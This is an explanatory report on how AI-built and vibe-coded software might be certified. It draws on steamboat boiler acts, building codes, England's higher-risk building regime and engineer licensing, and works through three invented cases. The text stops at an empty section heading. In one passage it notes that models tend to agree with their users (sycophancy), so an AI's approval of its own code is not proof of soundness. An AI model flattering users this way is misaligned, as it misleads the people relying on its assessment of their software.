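# Certifying AI-Built Software: Tiers of Assurance and Who Should Certify

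## AI-built software and the ways of vouching for it

AI-built software is software in which an AI model wrote most of the code, following a person's instructions. That person may be a professional programmer who reads every line the model produces, but increasingly it is someone who has never written a program, such as a teacher or a shop owner. Both end up with working products that can look the same from the outside.

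The second way of working is called "vibe coding", a term from a post on X by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, on 2 February 2025. He described building small projects by talking to an AI tool, accepting every change it proposed and pasting error messages back in until they went away, so that he could "forget that the code even exists". (Some accounts put the post four days later, but O'Toole (2025), in *Word*, a mailing-list note on the new term, recorded the timestamp.) People soon stretched the phrase to cover any programming with AI help. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, argues for keeping it narrow. Many programmers now let AI write all their program code but still review it and care how it is organised, which Fowler thinks is a different activity with different consequences. In the narrow sense, vibe coding means building software by instructing an AI and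 accepting its program code with little or no reading of it, so plenty of AI-built software is not vibe-coded.

### From a prompt to a running app

The maker, meaning the person or organisation that has the software built and puts it into use or on the market, types a description of it into an AI tool. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) gives a typical example, a task dashboard for a team with finished and upcoming tasks, a weekly timeline, and filters for each person and project. The model writes the code and the tool runs it. The maker checks the result, describes any problem in plain words, such as a timeline that starts on the wrong day, and gets a new version. This usually takes several rounds. Some makers put everything into one long prompt, which is quick but works only if they know exactly what they want. Others go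 feature by feature, which gives them more chances to catch mistakes.

Before other people can use an app, its code needs a computer that stays on, a database to store information, and a way for users to log in. Setting these up used to be a separate job that required its own skills. Lovable, a Swedish company whose service turns plain-language descriptions into apps, has included hosting, databases, storage and logins in its product since September 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra. A non-programmer can therefore describe an app in a sentence and get a working web address without doing any of this setup.

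Many people build software with AI. Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at Lovable, reports in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that customers were starting 1.2 million projects a week there in November 2026. A year earlier, the company's chief executive, Osika (2025), gave a figure of 100,000 a day, or about 700,000 a week, in *One year of Lovable*. A project is anything a customer starts, so the count includes experiments that nobody opened twice. But people do use the apps built on the service, which Verna says get more than a billion visits a month. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people building on it describe their role as non-technical, and that nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, some of them in healthcare.

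TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* (2026) cites estimates by the market-data firm Sensor Tower of almost 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, against around 600,000 in the whole of 2025. TechSpot attributes the rise mainly to people with little or no coding experience, though a count of new apps cannot by itself show who or what wrote them. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) notes that downloads grew by only 2% over the same months, so many of the new apps must have very few users. Apple approves each app before listing it, but web apps like those Lovable's customers make can go live without outside review, and nobody keeps a central count of them.

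### Making software and having grounds to trust it

Someone who writes a program by hand has to understand it at least roughly at the time, so there is one person who can explain what it does and why. With vibe coding, a person can make a program that nobody has understood.

In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) separates the two by what a person does with the code after it is written. Willison, an enthusiast who had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments, counts model-written code as ordinary software development if a person has reviewed it, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else.

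A maker who has done none of this still has some evidence, because the app runs, but that is evidence only about the things the maker tried. The person who asked for the task dashboard can see that it lists the right tasks, but not whether a stranger could fetch the same list straight from the database without logging in, or what happens to the timeline in the week the clocks change. Fowler adds that an AI asked to improve one part of a program may introduce errors in a part that should have stayed the same, so a successful trial last week is limited evidence that today's version works.

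Asking the AI whether its work is sound is not a reliable check either. Models tend to agree with the person using them, which is known as sycophancy, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organisations not to treat such agreement as proof that code is correct or secure. An AI can also write tests, run them and look for flaws, and the results may be good evidence because somebody else could examine them.

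Not every user of software, or even every maker, needs to read its code. People drive cars without having seen the design drawings, relying on someone else to have checked them and on some reason to believe that person was competent and honest.

### Who vouches, and on what evidence

Those drivers have assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a product does what it should and avoids stated harms. A maker who feels sure of a product but has no evidence has confidence without assurance. Assurance is also limited to the specific claims the evidence supports. For example, tests may give excellent assurance that a kettle will not electrocute anyone but none about how long it will last.

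Checks are usually classified by who gathers the evidence and what interest they have in the product. In a first-party check, the maker does the checking, as when a kettle manufacturer tests its own kettles. A second-party check is made by or for a customer, such as a hotel chain that sends an engineer to the factory before buying five thousand kettles. A third-party check comes from someone who neither makes the kettles nor wants to buy them, such as an independent laboratory. The manufacturer knows the product best but has the most to gain from a pass. The laboratory has less reason to be lenient, although the manufacturer often pays for its work.

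Checks become public promises mainly through self-declaration and certification. A self-declaration is the maker's own formal statement that the product meets the requirements, and a customer or a court can hold the maker to it. Certification is a formal statement by a separate body, the certifier, that a product, process or person meets stated requirements. Certifiers are themselves checked through accreditation, which is official recognition that they are competent and independent.

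Lovable announced in August 2026, in *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), that it had earned certification under AIUC-1, a security standard for AI agents. The certification covers Lovable's own product, not the roughly 60 million projects that customers had created with it by then.

Under the Canadian guidance, organisations add review, testing and approval as the risk rises, so a prototype without sensitive data gets less scrutiny than a login system that handles personal information. A formal scheme replaces this gradual increase with tiers. Each tier is a class of products that must meet the same level of assurance.

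Societies had to settle such questions for steam boilers, buildings, bridges and electrical goods long before anyone wrote software, and three mechanisms came out of it. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what somebody examines:

- Under a safety code, which is a written set of technical rules with legal or contractual force, an inspector examines the thing built.
- Under licensing, a board examines the person, and the public then relies on that person's judgement.
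- Under product certification, a laboratory or similar body examines a sample, or the process that produces all the rest.

### Three cases

Whether any of these suits AI-built software depends a good deal on the software. Three invented cases mark out the range.

**Case (a): the chore rota.** A household of five keeps arguing about whose turn it is to take out the bins, so one of the adults describes a rota to an app-building service and has a working web app the same evening. The app holds five first names, a list of chores and a weekly rotation, and it sends a reminder on Sundays. Nobody outside the household uses it, nobody has paid for it and nobody has read its code. If it fails, a chore gets missed. If its contents leaked, a stranger would learn some first names and who does which chores.

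**Case (b), the clinic system.** The owner of a small physiotherapy clinic, who cannot program, pays for booking software she dislikes, so she uses AI to build a browser-based replacement. At first it only takes appointments, but she later adds patient records with contact details, treatment notes and allergies. Two colleagues at other clinics ask to use it, and a year later twelve clinics pay her a monthly subscription, with the records of about nine thousand patients in a single database. She still improves the system by prompting most weeks, and each change reaches all twelve clinics at once. The system stores what staff type in and recommends no treatment, but it could still show one clinic's patient records to another, lose a month of notes, or record an allergy under the wrong patient.

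Real products come close to this. One customer story in Lovable's August announcement is about Nursa Study, a product for nursing schools that a vice-president at the US company Nursa built in a weekend.

**Case (c): the insulin app.** A parent has an eight-year-old with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. The child wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. The parent uses an AI to write a phone app that reads the sensor every five minutes, calculates a dose and sends it to the pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, sometimes within hours, and too little is also dangerous. The parent watches the app closely for months, corrects it by prompting the AI, and finds that the child's blood sugar has never been steadier. The parent then puts the code online for other families to use for free, and about three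 hundred install it. Some have their own AI tools alter it, and the parent doesn't know who they are or what they changed. The calculation still contains a maximum dose chosen for one eight-year-old, which is far too high for a toddler.

Case (c) is hobby software, which is made for personal use or sharing, with no commercial purpose. It is also safety-critical software, whose failure can directly cause death or serious injury. Software can be both, and the cases show that whether a maker charges for it is a poor guide to its danger. The parent in case (c) charges nothing for an app that can kill a child overnight, while the owner in case (b) charges for a system that does not pose that risk.

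The cases also differ in how well they fit programmers' advice to one another. Fowler considers vibe coding best for disposable software whose only users are its author or a close group who understand and accept the risks. The chore rota fits that description exactly. The clinic system and the insulin app both began close to it, then gradually moved away as they gained subscribers or downloads. In a note written for a journalist, Willison (2025), in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?*, warned that a good enough prototype often comes under pressure to go into real use. Nothing in that process requires the clinic owner or the parent to have somebody check the software.

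### Cheap generation and diffuse authorship

There are two reasons to doubt that the old mechanisms will simply carry over.

The first is cheap generation. A boiler or an apartment block takes money and months to make, so the number of them is limited, they change slowly, and inspecting one costs little compared with building it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as reported in The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*, expects AI tools to make it faster and cheaper for organisations to build "bespoke enough" software than to subscribe to somebody else's. Checking such software may then cost many times more than making it, and the clinic owner may have changed her system again before an examiner finishes checking last week's version.

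The second is diffuse authorship. All three mechanisms work best when someone knows how the software was built and can answer for it, and licensing requires such a person. Willison holds that developers who put their name to code should understand how and why it works. In case (c), that person is hard to identify. The parent described what the app should do, a model wrote it, a company trained the model, and a stranger's AI may have rewritten the part that sets the dose.

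## Boiler and building codes: rules enforced by inspection

The first federal safety regulation in the United States covered steamboats. From the 1810s, high-pressure engines drove boats up the Mississippi and its tributaries, and their boilers kept bursting. The Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies software accidents, cites that count in a 1992 essay comparing early steam engines with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

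Congress tended to act after an especially bad explosion. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the government responded after the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing some 60 people. It paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, whose researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved several popular theories, including one that water in a hot boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. No law followed until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151. That July Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, and in 1852 it passed a much stronger act for passenger boats.

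### The steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852

| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | Anyone skilled whom a federal judge appointed when an owner applied | Two standing inspectors in each district, one for hulls and one for boilers, under nine supervisors whom the President appointed |
| Who paid | The owner paid each inspector $5 per inspection | The owner paid customs $20 to $35 a year, and the Treasury paid inspectors a fixed salary |
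| What they tested | A "thorough examination" of the boilers every six months, with no set test | A yearly pressure test, plus checks on valves, gauges, water supply and iron plates |
| Who needed a licence | No member of the crew, though owners had to hire "experienced and skilful engineers" | Every engineer and pilot, renewable each year |
| Which boats | All steam vessels carrying goods or passengers | Passenger steamers, except ferries, tugs and small canal boats |

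The 1838 act only required an inspector to give an opinion that the boilers were sound, and the person who wanted that opinion paid the fee. Langlois and colleagues describe many of these inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent, and add that even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing useful by looking at a boiler from the outside.

The 1852 act required inspectors to fill the boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times what the boat would use in service. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits under this test instead of exploding. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch walls was limited to 110 pounds per square inch in service, which meant a test at 165. The Treasury supplied uniform instruments so that a boiler would get the same result in Pittsburgh as in New Orleans.

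Under section 31 of the 1852 act, boat owners still paid a yearly charge for inspection, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost, as western owners had wanted. The money now went to the customs office, and an inspector earned the same salary whether a boat passed or failed. Inspectors who took any other fee lost their post and could go to prison. If inspectors refused to approve a boat, they had to explain why in writing, and the owner could appeal to a supervisor. Owners could not shop around for approval, because no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had dealt with the objections.

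The act still had two weaknesses, the first being its list of exempt boats. A supporter of the act, writing as "An Engineer" in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* in August 1853, thought ferries and canal boats were as dangerous as any other kind. By this account, the drafters had wanted the act to cover them but gave up because the shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt and others would have defeated the whole bill.

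The second was the Evans safety guard, a device the Treasury backed. It was meant to warn of an unsafe boiler with a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, found that hundreds of boats carried it by 1855, although it apparently worked badly. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and resented losing control of their own machinery, and by the early 1860s they had got rid of them.

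### Whether the inspections worked

Explosions became much rarer after 1852, but they had already been getting rarer for decades. To separate the later drop from the earlier trend, Langlois and colleagues calculated the number of explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860. One person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

That rate was about 0.101 in 1830, 0.0079 in 1852 and 0.0022 in 1853. The 1830 figure is a misleading starting point because the rate was 0.016 the year before and 0.011 the year after. It is also probably too high, because the paper's table gives 1830 the same mileage as 1828 although the tonnage afloat had grown by more than a quarter. Even without 1830, the decline before 1852 is large. Between 1825 and 1852, explosions rose from about four a year to sixteen, but travel grew forty-fold, so the risk per mile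 fell by roughly 90%.

Several improvements explain the earlier decline. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pump that supplied the boilers with water ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. An independent pump, nicknamed the "doctor", spread shortly before 1852 and removed that cause. Builders also replaced cast iron with wrought iron in the boiler ends. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report that explained the Franklin Institute's findings.

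The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much the logarithm of the explosion rate depended on time, the average age of the fleet, how heavily boats were loaded, and a variable marking the years from 1853 on. The coefficient on the 1853 variable was −1.05, which means the explosion rate was about 65% lower than the other factors would predict. For deaths, the drop was about 83%. A similar variable for the 1838 act never had a significant effect.

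They also projected the pre-1852 trend forward, as if Congress had done nothing. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095, more than four times the actual one. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, compared with an actual rate of 0.0022. Multiplied by traffic, the projected rates give about 130 explosions over those eight years, compared with the 47 that happened.

The paper is a first draft with 36 yearly observations, and a variable that switches on in 1853 also picks up anything else that changed around then, including the new pumps. Moving the switch to 1848 or 1850 made the effect vanish, while moving it to 1854 or 1856 only weakened it. That fits a real break at 1852, which the paper attributes mainly to the pressure tests. The law seems to have brought forward by some years a level of safety that better engineering was already approaching, which greatly benefited people travelling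 in the 1850s.

### Insurers, a shoe factory and the ASME boiler code

The 1852 act did not cover boilers on land, which went on exploding. Insurance companies began inspecting some of them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own inspectors to the boilers it covered. An insurer has to pay when a boiler bursts, so its inspectors have more reason to be thorough than inspectors who collect a $5 fee from the owner. But these inspections protected only people near insured boilers. Leveson reports 14 deaths from boiler explosions in Britain in 1905, compared with 383 in the United States, and credits Britain's stricter standards. The figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

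On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, injuring 117 and flattening the building. Massachusetts then wrote boiler rules, and other states began to adopt different ones, so a manufacturer could sell a boiler in one state but not in the next. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) started work on a common set of rules. It published the first edition in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

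ASME is a private society, and its boiler code has legal force only where a government adopts it. By the early 2000s every Canadian province and 49 US states had adopted parts of it. The 2001 edition ran to more than 16,000 pages, and more than 800 volunteers were working on it at any one time. Because a new edition takes years, ASME publishes "code cases", which permit a new material or method that the existing rules do not cover. Anyone writing rules for a product that changes faster will need a similar way to update them between editions. ASME calls the safety record of equipment made to its rules outstanding, but gives no figures.

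### From city fires to the occupancy certificate

Building codes have a similar history, with larger disasters. The London fire of 1666 destroyed some 15,000 buildings, according to IBHS's *The Benefits of Statewide Building Codes* (2019), a guide from an institute that US insurers fund. The Rebuilding Act of 1667 then required outside walls of brick or stone. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed 17,000 buildings and left nearly 100,000 people homeless, and the city passed a new building code four years later. After the 1925 earthquake in Santa Barbara, California, the city required buildings to withstand sideways forces. *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes* (Landwehr, 2013) lists this as the first seismic requirement in a building code. Carl Landwehr, a computer security researcher, later proposed something similar for software.

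Rule-makers still base new rules on past failures. NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, has investigated building collapses for more than fifty years and helps turn its findings into new requirements.

In the United States, a building code usually starts as a model code, which a private body drafts and which has no legal force until a government adopts it. The best known is the *International Building Code*, from the International Code Council (ICC). States and cities often make local changes when they adopt it. The federal housing department, HUD, advises against too many changes, because builders must learn each one and a jurisdiction that writes its own rules must also pay to keep them current. California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, complains that a side agreement gives homebuilders four of the eleven seats on the ICC's residential drafting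 panels. It also complains that officials who vote there risk their careers over a safety lapse but never over higher costs.

Once the rules are law, a project goes through several checks:

1. The owner or builder applies for a permit and submits drawings.
2. An official compares the drawings with the building code, which is called plan review, and issues the permit or asks for changes.
3. Inspectors visit at set stages, such as when the foundations are open and before anyone covers the wiring. If a contractor closes a wall too early, they can have it opened again, as MIT Technology Review's *imposing security* notes in a comparison with software, whose developers often write and run their own tests.
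4. After a final inspection the authority issues a certificate of occupancy, and people may move in.

The rules are either prescriptive or performance rules. A prescriptive rule specifies a method, such as a brick outer wall. A performance rule specifies a result, such as withstanding a 100-mile-an-hour wind, and lets the designer choose the method, including a new one. An inspector can check a prescriptive rule by looking, but checking a performance rule takes calculations or tests. If the Treasury had set a performance rule for boiler warnings in the 1850s, engineers could have replaced the Evans guard with a device that worked.

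### How building codes sort buildings

Few buildings get the full treatment. The *International Building Code* puts structures into four risk categories, according to what their failure would do to people:

- Category I covers barns, minor storage buildings and others that people seldom enter.
- Category II is the default and holds most houses, shops and offices.
- Category III includes places where a collapse would endanger many people at once, such as a theatre for more than 300.
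- Category IV is for buildings a town needs after a disaster, such as fire stations and emergency hospitals.

Engineers then use the category in their calculations. For a Category IV building, they must allow for one and a half times the earthquake force they would use for an ordinary office on the same ground.

A building's use decides its category, regardless of the builder's qualifications or the price of the work, so a warehouse that becomes a nightclub needs a new certificate. This rule suits the clinic system in case (b) well, because the system grew from bookings to patient records, and then to other clinics' records. A building official would have treated that growth as two changes of use.

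Works at the bottom of the scale need no permit. The model text exempts sheds of up to 120 square feet (about 11 square metres), low fences, painting and tiling, though local versions vary. Exempt work must still comply with the building code, so an owner whose shed falls on a neighbour cannot use the exemption as a defence. The chore rota in case (a) is the software equivalent of such a shed.

Many places also let people build their own home without a contractor's licence, though these owner-builders usually still need a permit and inspections. Florida allows this only if the home is for the owner's own use, and the law presumes that a home sold or let within a year of completion was built for sale or letting. Applied to software, that rule would cover the clinic owner but not the parent in case (c), who never sold anything and whose app reached three hundred families.

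### England's regime for higher-risk buildings

The June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. Flames spread up the outside of the block through cladding fitted during a refurbishment that building control had passed, and the public inquiry also found serious faults in the certificates for the products used. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which created a separate regime for residential blocks of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. Developers of other buildings in England can hire a private firm to check compliance, but a public Building Safety Regulator checks these blocks, so their developers can no longer choose their own examiner.

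A project passes three "gateways", one at planning permission, one before construction starts and one before anyone moves in. The second is the strictest because work cannot begin until the regulator has approved a detailed design. At the third, the regulator compares the finished block with the records. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* describes this last gateway as a test of record-keeping.

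The regime soon became best known for the queue at its second gateway. The regulations allow twelve weeks for a new block and eight for work on an existing one. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reported in October that approvals were taking 33 weeks. Replacing dangerous cladding also needs this approval, and the number of blocks waiting for that work had risen by 12% since January. Loc gives a total of 4,697 blocks under monitoring for possible work. New housing had fared better. *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (Construction Enquirer, 2026) reported in June that the regulator had decided schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes in twelve weeks, more than were coming in. Delays also raise costs outside new building. *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims* (Simmons, 2026) gives the example of tenants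 displaced by a fire, whose insurers pay for temporary housing and lost rent until the regulator approves the repairs.

A regulator that examines each project in depth can work only if few projects qualify. England's regulator has struggled even though it covers only a small share of the country's buildings.

### Evidence that building codes reduce losses

IBHS, which advocates for modern building codes, says they work when governments adopt and enforce them. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, a 2021 study by the economists Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower, provides stronger evidence. It compares American houses of different ages that faced the same wildfire. California tightened its rules for fire-prone areas after a deadly fire in Oakland in 1991, and again in 2008. A house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one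 built in 1990, a reduction of about 40%.

The improvement appeared abruptly at the dates when the rules changed, and Baylis and Boomhower found no such jump in parts of California outside the rules or in states without them. The newness of the houses alone therefore probably doesn't explain it. Neighbouring houses benefited too, because a house that doesn't catch fire doesn't spread it to them. The main limit is that the rules apply to new construction, so for decades most of the houses in a fire's path may be older than the rules.

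### Leveson's steam engines and Landwehr's building code

Leveson wrote her essay when engineers were starting to put computers in charge of aircraft and nuclear plants. Early boilers had safety valves and plugs designed to melt before the boiler grew too hot, yet explosions continued because nobody understood well enough what happened inside. She saw the same problem in software. One popular technique had several teams write the same program separately and used the majority answer, on the assumption that the teams would make different mistakes. Experiments cast doubt on that assumption, which looks weaker still if a single AI model writes all the versions.

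Her other parallel is about how people really behave. Designers of steam engines assumed careful operators, but owners could make money by overriding the safety devices. Congress addressed this in 1852 by letting inspectors put one safety valve wholly beyond the crew's control. Leveson's modern example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s whose manufacturer replaced the physical interlocks with software. It gave several patients massive overdoses, some fatal, before the manufacturer restored hardware protection. For the insulin app in case (c), the equivalent of the locked valve would be a maximum dose set inside the pump, which no app or AI could raise.

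Leveson is wary of detailed rules because a standard that prescribes a technique may lag behind better techniques, and manufacturers may feel no duty to do more than it requires. She prefers general criteria and competent people who take responsibility for meeting them.

Landwehr proposed a building code for software in a 2013 lecture, *A Building Code for Building Code*, and returned to the idea in *We Need a Building Code For Building Code* (2015). Attackers mostly exploit a few familiar coding mistakes. The Heartbleed flaw, which sat in widely used encryption software for more than two years, came from a missing check on the size of a block of memory. Some programming languages make that mistake impossible, and tools can search for other mistakes automatically. Landwehr argues that experts should therefore write down what a sound program must avoid, as builders do for buildings. They should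 leave out any requirement that only an expert reading the program closely could check, because there will never be enough experts.

In November 2014, forty people from industry, universities and government met in New Orleans to draft such a document for medical devices. Their draft, reported in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (Landwehr, 2015), lists the weaknesses each requirement addresses and what an outside evaluator would need to check it. One item is the use of a programming language that rules out memory errors. Another, borrowed from aircraft software, is a demanding kind of testing that must show every condition in the program changing the outcome. The draft leaves open who would decide whether a product complies. It allows that companies might declare this themselves, but calls for an impartial outside group to review their statements.

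*Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (Landwehr and Valdes, 2017) did the same for the software that runs power systems. CSIRO, Australia's science agency, lists both drafts as examples in the *Building Code* entry of its catalogue of AI governance methods. Both drafts remain models without the force of law.

Landwehr compares the draft to rules about bricks that leave the architecture to others. Two of the three cases show how much such rules omit. The insulin app's fatal flaw is a maximum dose chosen for an eight-year-old. A program written in the safest language, with every line tested, would still give that dose to a toddler. The clinic system's worst failure would be showing one clinic's records to another, and the 2014 draft expressly leaves out most of the rules on who may see what. Landwehr knows this, and his 2013 slides quote a study which found that most software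 problems come from misunderstanding what the program should do, with security flaws a partial exception. The draft's rules nonetheless cover the part of software that a machine can check in every program at almost no cost.

### What could play the part of the permit

A building authority learns about planned work through permit applications, and it can withhold the permit. Inspectors can also spot a half-built house from the street. Software under development isn't visible in this way, so permits for it must come from someone who controls something the maker needs.

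For an app like the clinic system, that could be the hosting company. Lovable and similar services run the database and the logins, so they could notice when a project starts to hold health records or takes on paying customers from outside the business. They could then ask for evidence before the next version goes live. The chore rota would go live without review. App stores already check phone apps before listing them, though those checks are designed for the store's purposes and may not be the ones safety requires.

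Most permits would have to be automatic, based on the machine-checkable rules that Landwehr proposed, with people reviewing only the rest. If one in a thousand of the projects that customers start on Lovable needed an examiner, that company alone would generate 1,200 new cases a week. England's regulator has fallen months behind on a far smaller caseload.

Neither gate would have stopped the insulin app, because the parent posted the code online and the other families installed it themselves, without a host or a store. The pump was the only thing they could not do without, so only its manufacturer can refuse connections from software that nobody has checked.

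## Engineer licensing: a qualified person who signs

A building inspector sees a wall for a few minutes and cannot redo the calculations behind it. For a bridge or a large building in the United States, officials rely on drawings signed by a professional engineer, whom a state board has examined and licensed. An engineer who signs bad work can lose the licence.

The first engineer licensing law was a response to bad maps. People who want similar rules for software often describe licensing as a response to deaths, which is partly true of two states.

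### Bad maps, a dam and a school

Wyoming passed that law in 1907 without a disaster to prompt it. Anyone who wanted river water for irrigation had to file a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. *The Professional Engineering Century* (McGuirt, 2007) describes how Clarence Johnston, who became state engineer in 1903, found that lawyers, notaries and others without training were drawing these maps. The records were too inaccurate for his staff to supervise the water properly. Johnston and several colleagues wrote a bill requiring anyone who presented themselves as an engineer or land surveyor to register with a board of examiners. It passed despite opposition from people who had done well without standards. In a letter to a friend, Johnston later reported "a most astonishing change" in the maps within a few months. He was not an impartial judge of a law he helped write, but his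 office did see the maps from before and after.

The St Francis Dam north of Los Angeles, built on weak, faulted rock, failed in March 1928. The California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *2023-24 Sunset Review Report* (2024) puts the death toll at 409 to 450, though other accounts exceed 500. In 1929 the California legislature required civil engineers to register. It had already passed a registration act in 1925, but the governor never signed it because of a clerical error, as Webster reported in *Registration of Engineers in California* (1947). Licensing probably would not have saved the dam, because a board would almost certainly have licensed its designer, William Mulholland, the best-known water engineer in the state.

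On 18 March 1937, a gas leak caused an explosion that killed nearly 300 pupils and teachers at a school in New London, Texas. Ten weeks later, the state had a law licensing engineers. Engineers had been pushing for one since they formed the Texas Society of Professional Engineers in 1936, according to the society's *TSPE 90th Celebration*. Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, counts 40 states that already licensed some or all engineers by the time of the explosion, and observes that Texas and California acted much faster than other states, where the debate could last more than four years. The disasters in Texas and California therefore sped up laws that engineers were already asking for. Texas also made gas suppliers add a strong-smelling chemical so that people would notice a leak, which protects a school no matter who fitted its pipes.

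David Steinman, a bridge builder who founded the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argued that licensing laws protected both the public and "the good name of the profession". But mining, mechanical and electrical engineers objected to the California bill of 1929, and legislators got it passed by limiting it to civil engineers.

California extended registration to four more branches in 1947, the year a Los Angeles factory exploded and killed 15 people. The man in charge of its chemicals had posed as a chemical engineer. Here too the bill came 17 days before the explosion. The new rules restricted only the titles, so anyone could still do a chemical engineer's work under another name. Webster noted that the act set no punishment even for misusing the title. California still has both "practice acts", which reserve civil, electrical and mechanical engineering work for licensees,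 and "title acts", which restrict only the use of the title in nine other branches, including chemical and nuclear engineering.

### Responsible charge and the seal

Each state writes its own licensing law, but the state boards share a template through their association, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) bars anyone from practising engineering without a licence or an exemption. It defines engineering broadly, as any service or creative work that requires engineering education, training and experience and could affect public health, safety or welfare, including the design of products, machines and systems. Read literally, that could include designing an app that doses insulin.

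According to McGuirt, the usual route to a licence starts with an engineering degree and an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals. Candidates then work in their field for four years, taking on more as they go, before a second eight-hour exam. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors records that Texas required no exam before 1992, which made it hard and sometimes impossible for Texas engineers to get a licence in another state.

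A licensed engineer must be in responsible charge, which the Model Law defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work, but doesn't have to draw every line. North Carolina's rules, which the state's transportation department summarises for its engineers (NCDOT, 2026), require both control and full professional knowledge of the work. They also forbid engineers to take on work outside their competence, so an engineer who knows steel but not soils must bring in somebody qualified for the foundations.

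Engineers mark finished documents with a seal and a signature. Utah's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, lets engineers seal their own work and work that a subordinate or drafter prepared under their supervision. They may also seal another licensed professional's work after reviewing it thoroughly and making any necessary corrections. An engineer who stamps drawings for a fee without supervising or reviewing them breaks the law.

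Boards can reprimand, fine or suspend an engineer, or revoke the licence. North Carolina's can also restrict what an engineer may work on, or order more education or a new exam. Engineers there must act when somebody overrules their judgement and endangers the public, which can mean telling the authorities as well as the employer. The threat of discipline is a large part of why a stranger can rely on the seal, since an engineer could lose a licence that took years to earn over one careless signature.

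### The exemption for industry

Most American engineers have no licence and don't need one, mainly because the industrial exemption lets a company's employees do engineering for their employer without a licence. Texas adopted it in 1965 at the request of industry, which found the earlier rule unnecessarily restrictive. Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, reports that some people see these exemptions as a concession needed to get industry to accept licensing laws. Many states later widened the exemptions.

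As a result, only about 28% of engineers in the United States have a licence, NSPE's *Professional Regulation* estimates. In 2012 the share was 31% for civil engineers, whose plans usually go to a public authority for approval, and 9% for electrical engineers, who more often design products for a manufacturer.

NSPE wants states to phase the exemption out. It cites Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, where the exemption meant the law did not require licensed engineers. Federal rules written after the disaster now require a licensed engineer to approve changes to a well's casing and cement. NSPE has an interest in ending the exemption, since its members would gain work. The exemption also has some logic, because a large manufacturer has engineers who can check one another, a reputation to lose and enough money to pay for its mistakes. The clinic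 owner in case (b) and the parent in case (c) have none of these.

### What licensing does to price and quality

Economists worry that licensing lets a profession limit its own numbers and charge more. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2014) tested this on American civil, electrical and industrial engineers. It scored each state's rules on education, experience and exams, then used census survey data from 2001 to 2012 to compare pay under the strictest rules with pay elsewhere. Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2.4% more per hour. The gap shrank to 0.7%, too small to distinguish from zero, after adjustment for the engineers' age, schooling and experience and for lasting differences between states. The effect on hours worked was similarly small.

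The exemption may explain this, because an exam can raise pay only if it keeps people who fail it from doing the work, and most engineers can work without passing it. The study probably understates the effect on licensed engineers, since it measured the rules of the state where engineers worked and did not identify who held a licence.

The study did not look at quality, which is harder to measure. Golden concedes that nobody can know how many failures licensing has prevented. Quality is easier to measure in dentistry, because dentists treat many people and teeth are easy to examine. Morris Kleiner, one of the three economists, had earlier studied dental licensing with Robert Kudrle. They found that stricter state licensing raised prices, but Air Force recruits from the stricter states had no better teeth. This result may not apply to engineering, where failures can do more harm, but it is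 a reason not to assume that a harder exam means safer software. The better argument for licensing engineers is that it provides a known person who understands the work and has good reason to refuse to sign if it is unsafe.

### The software engineering exam

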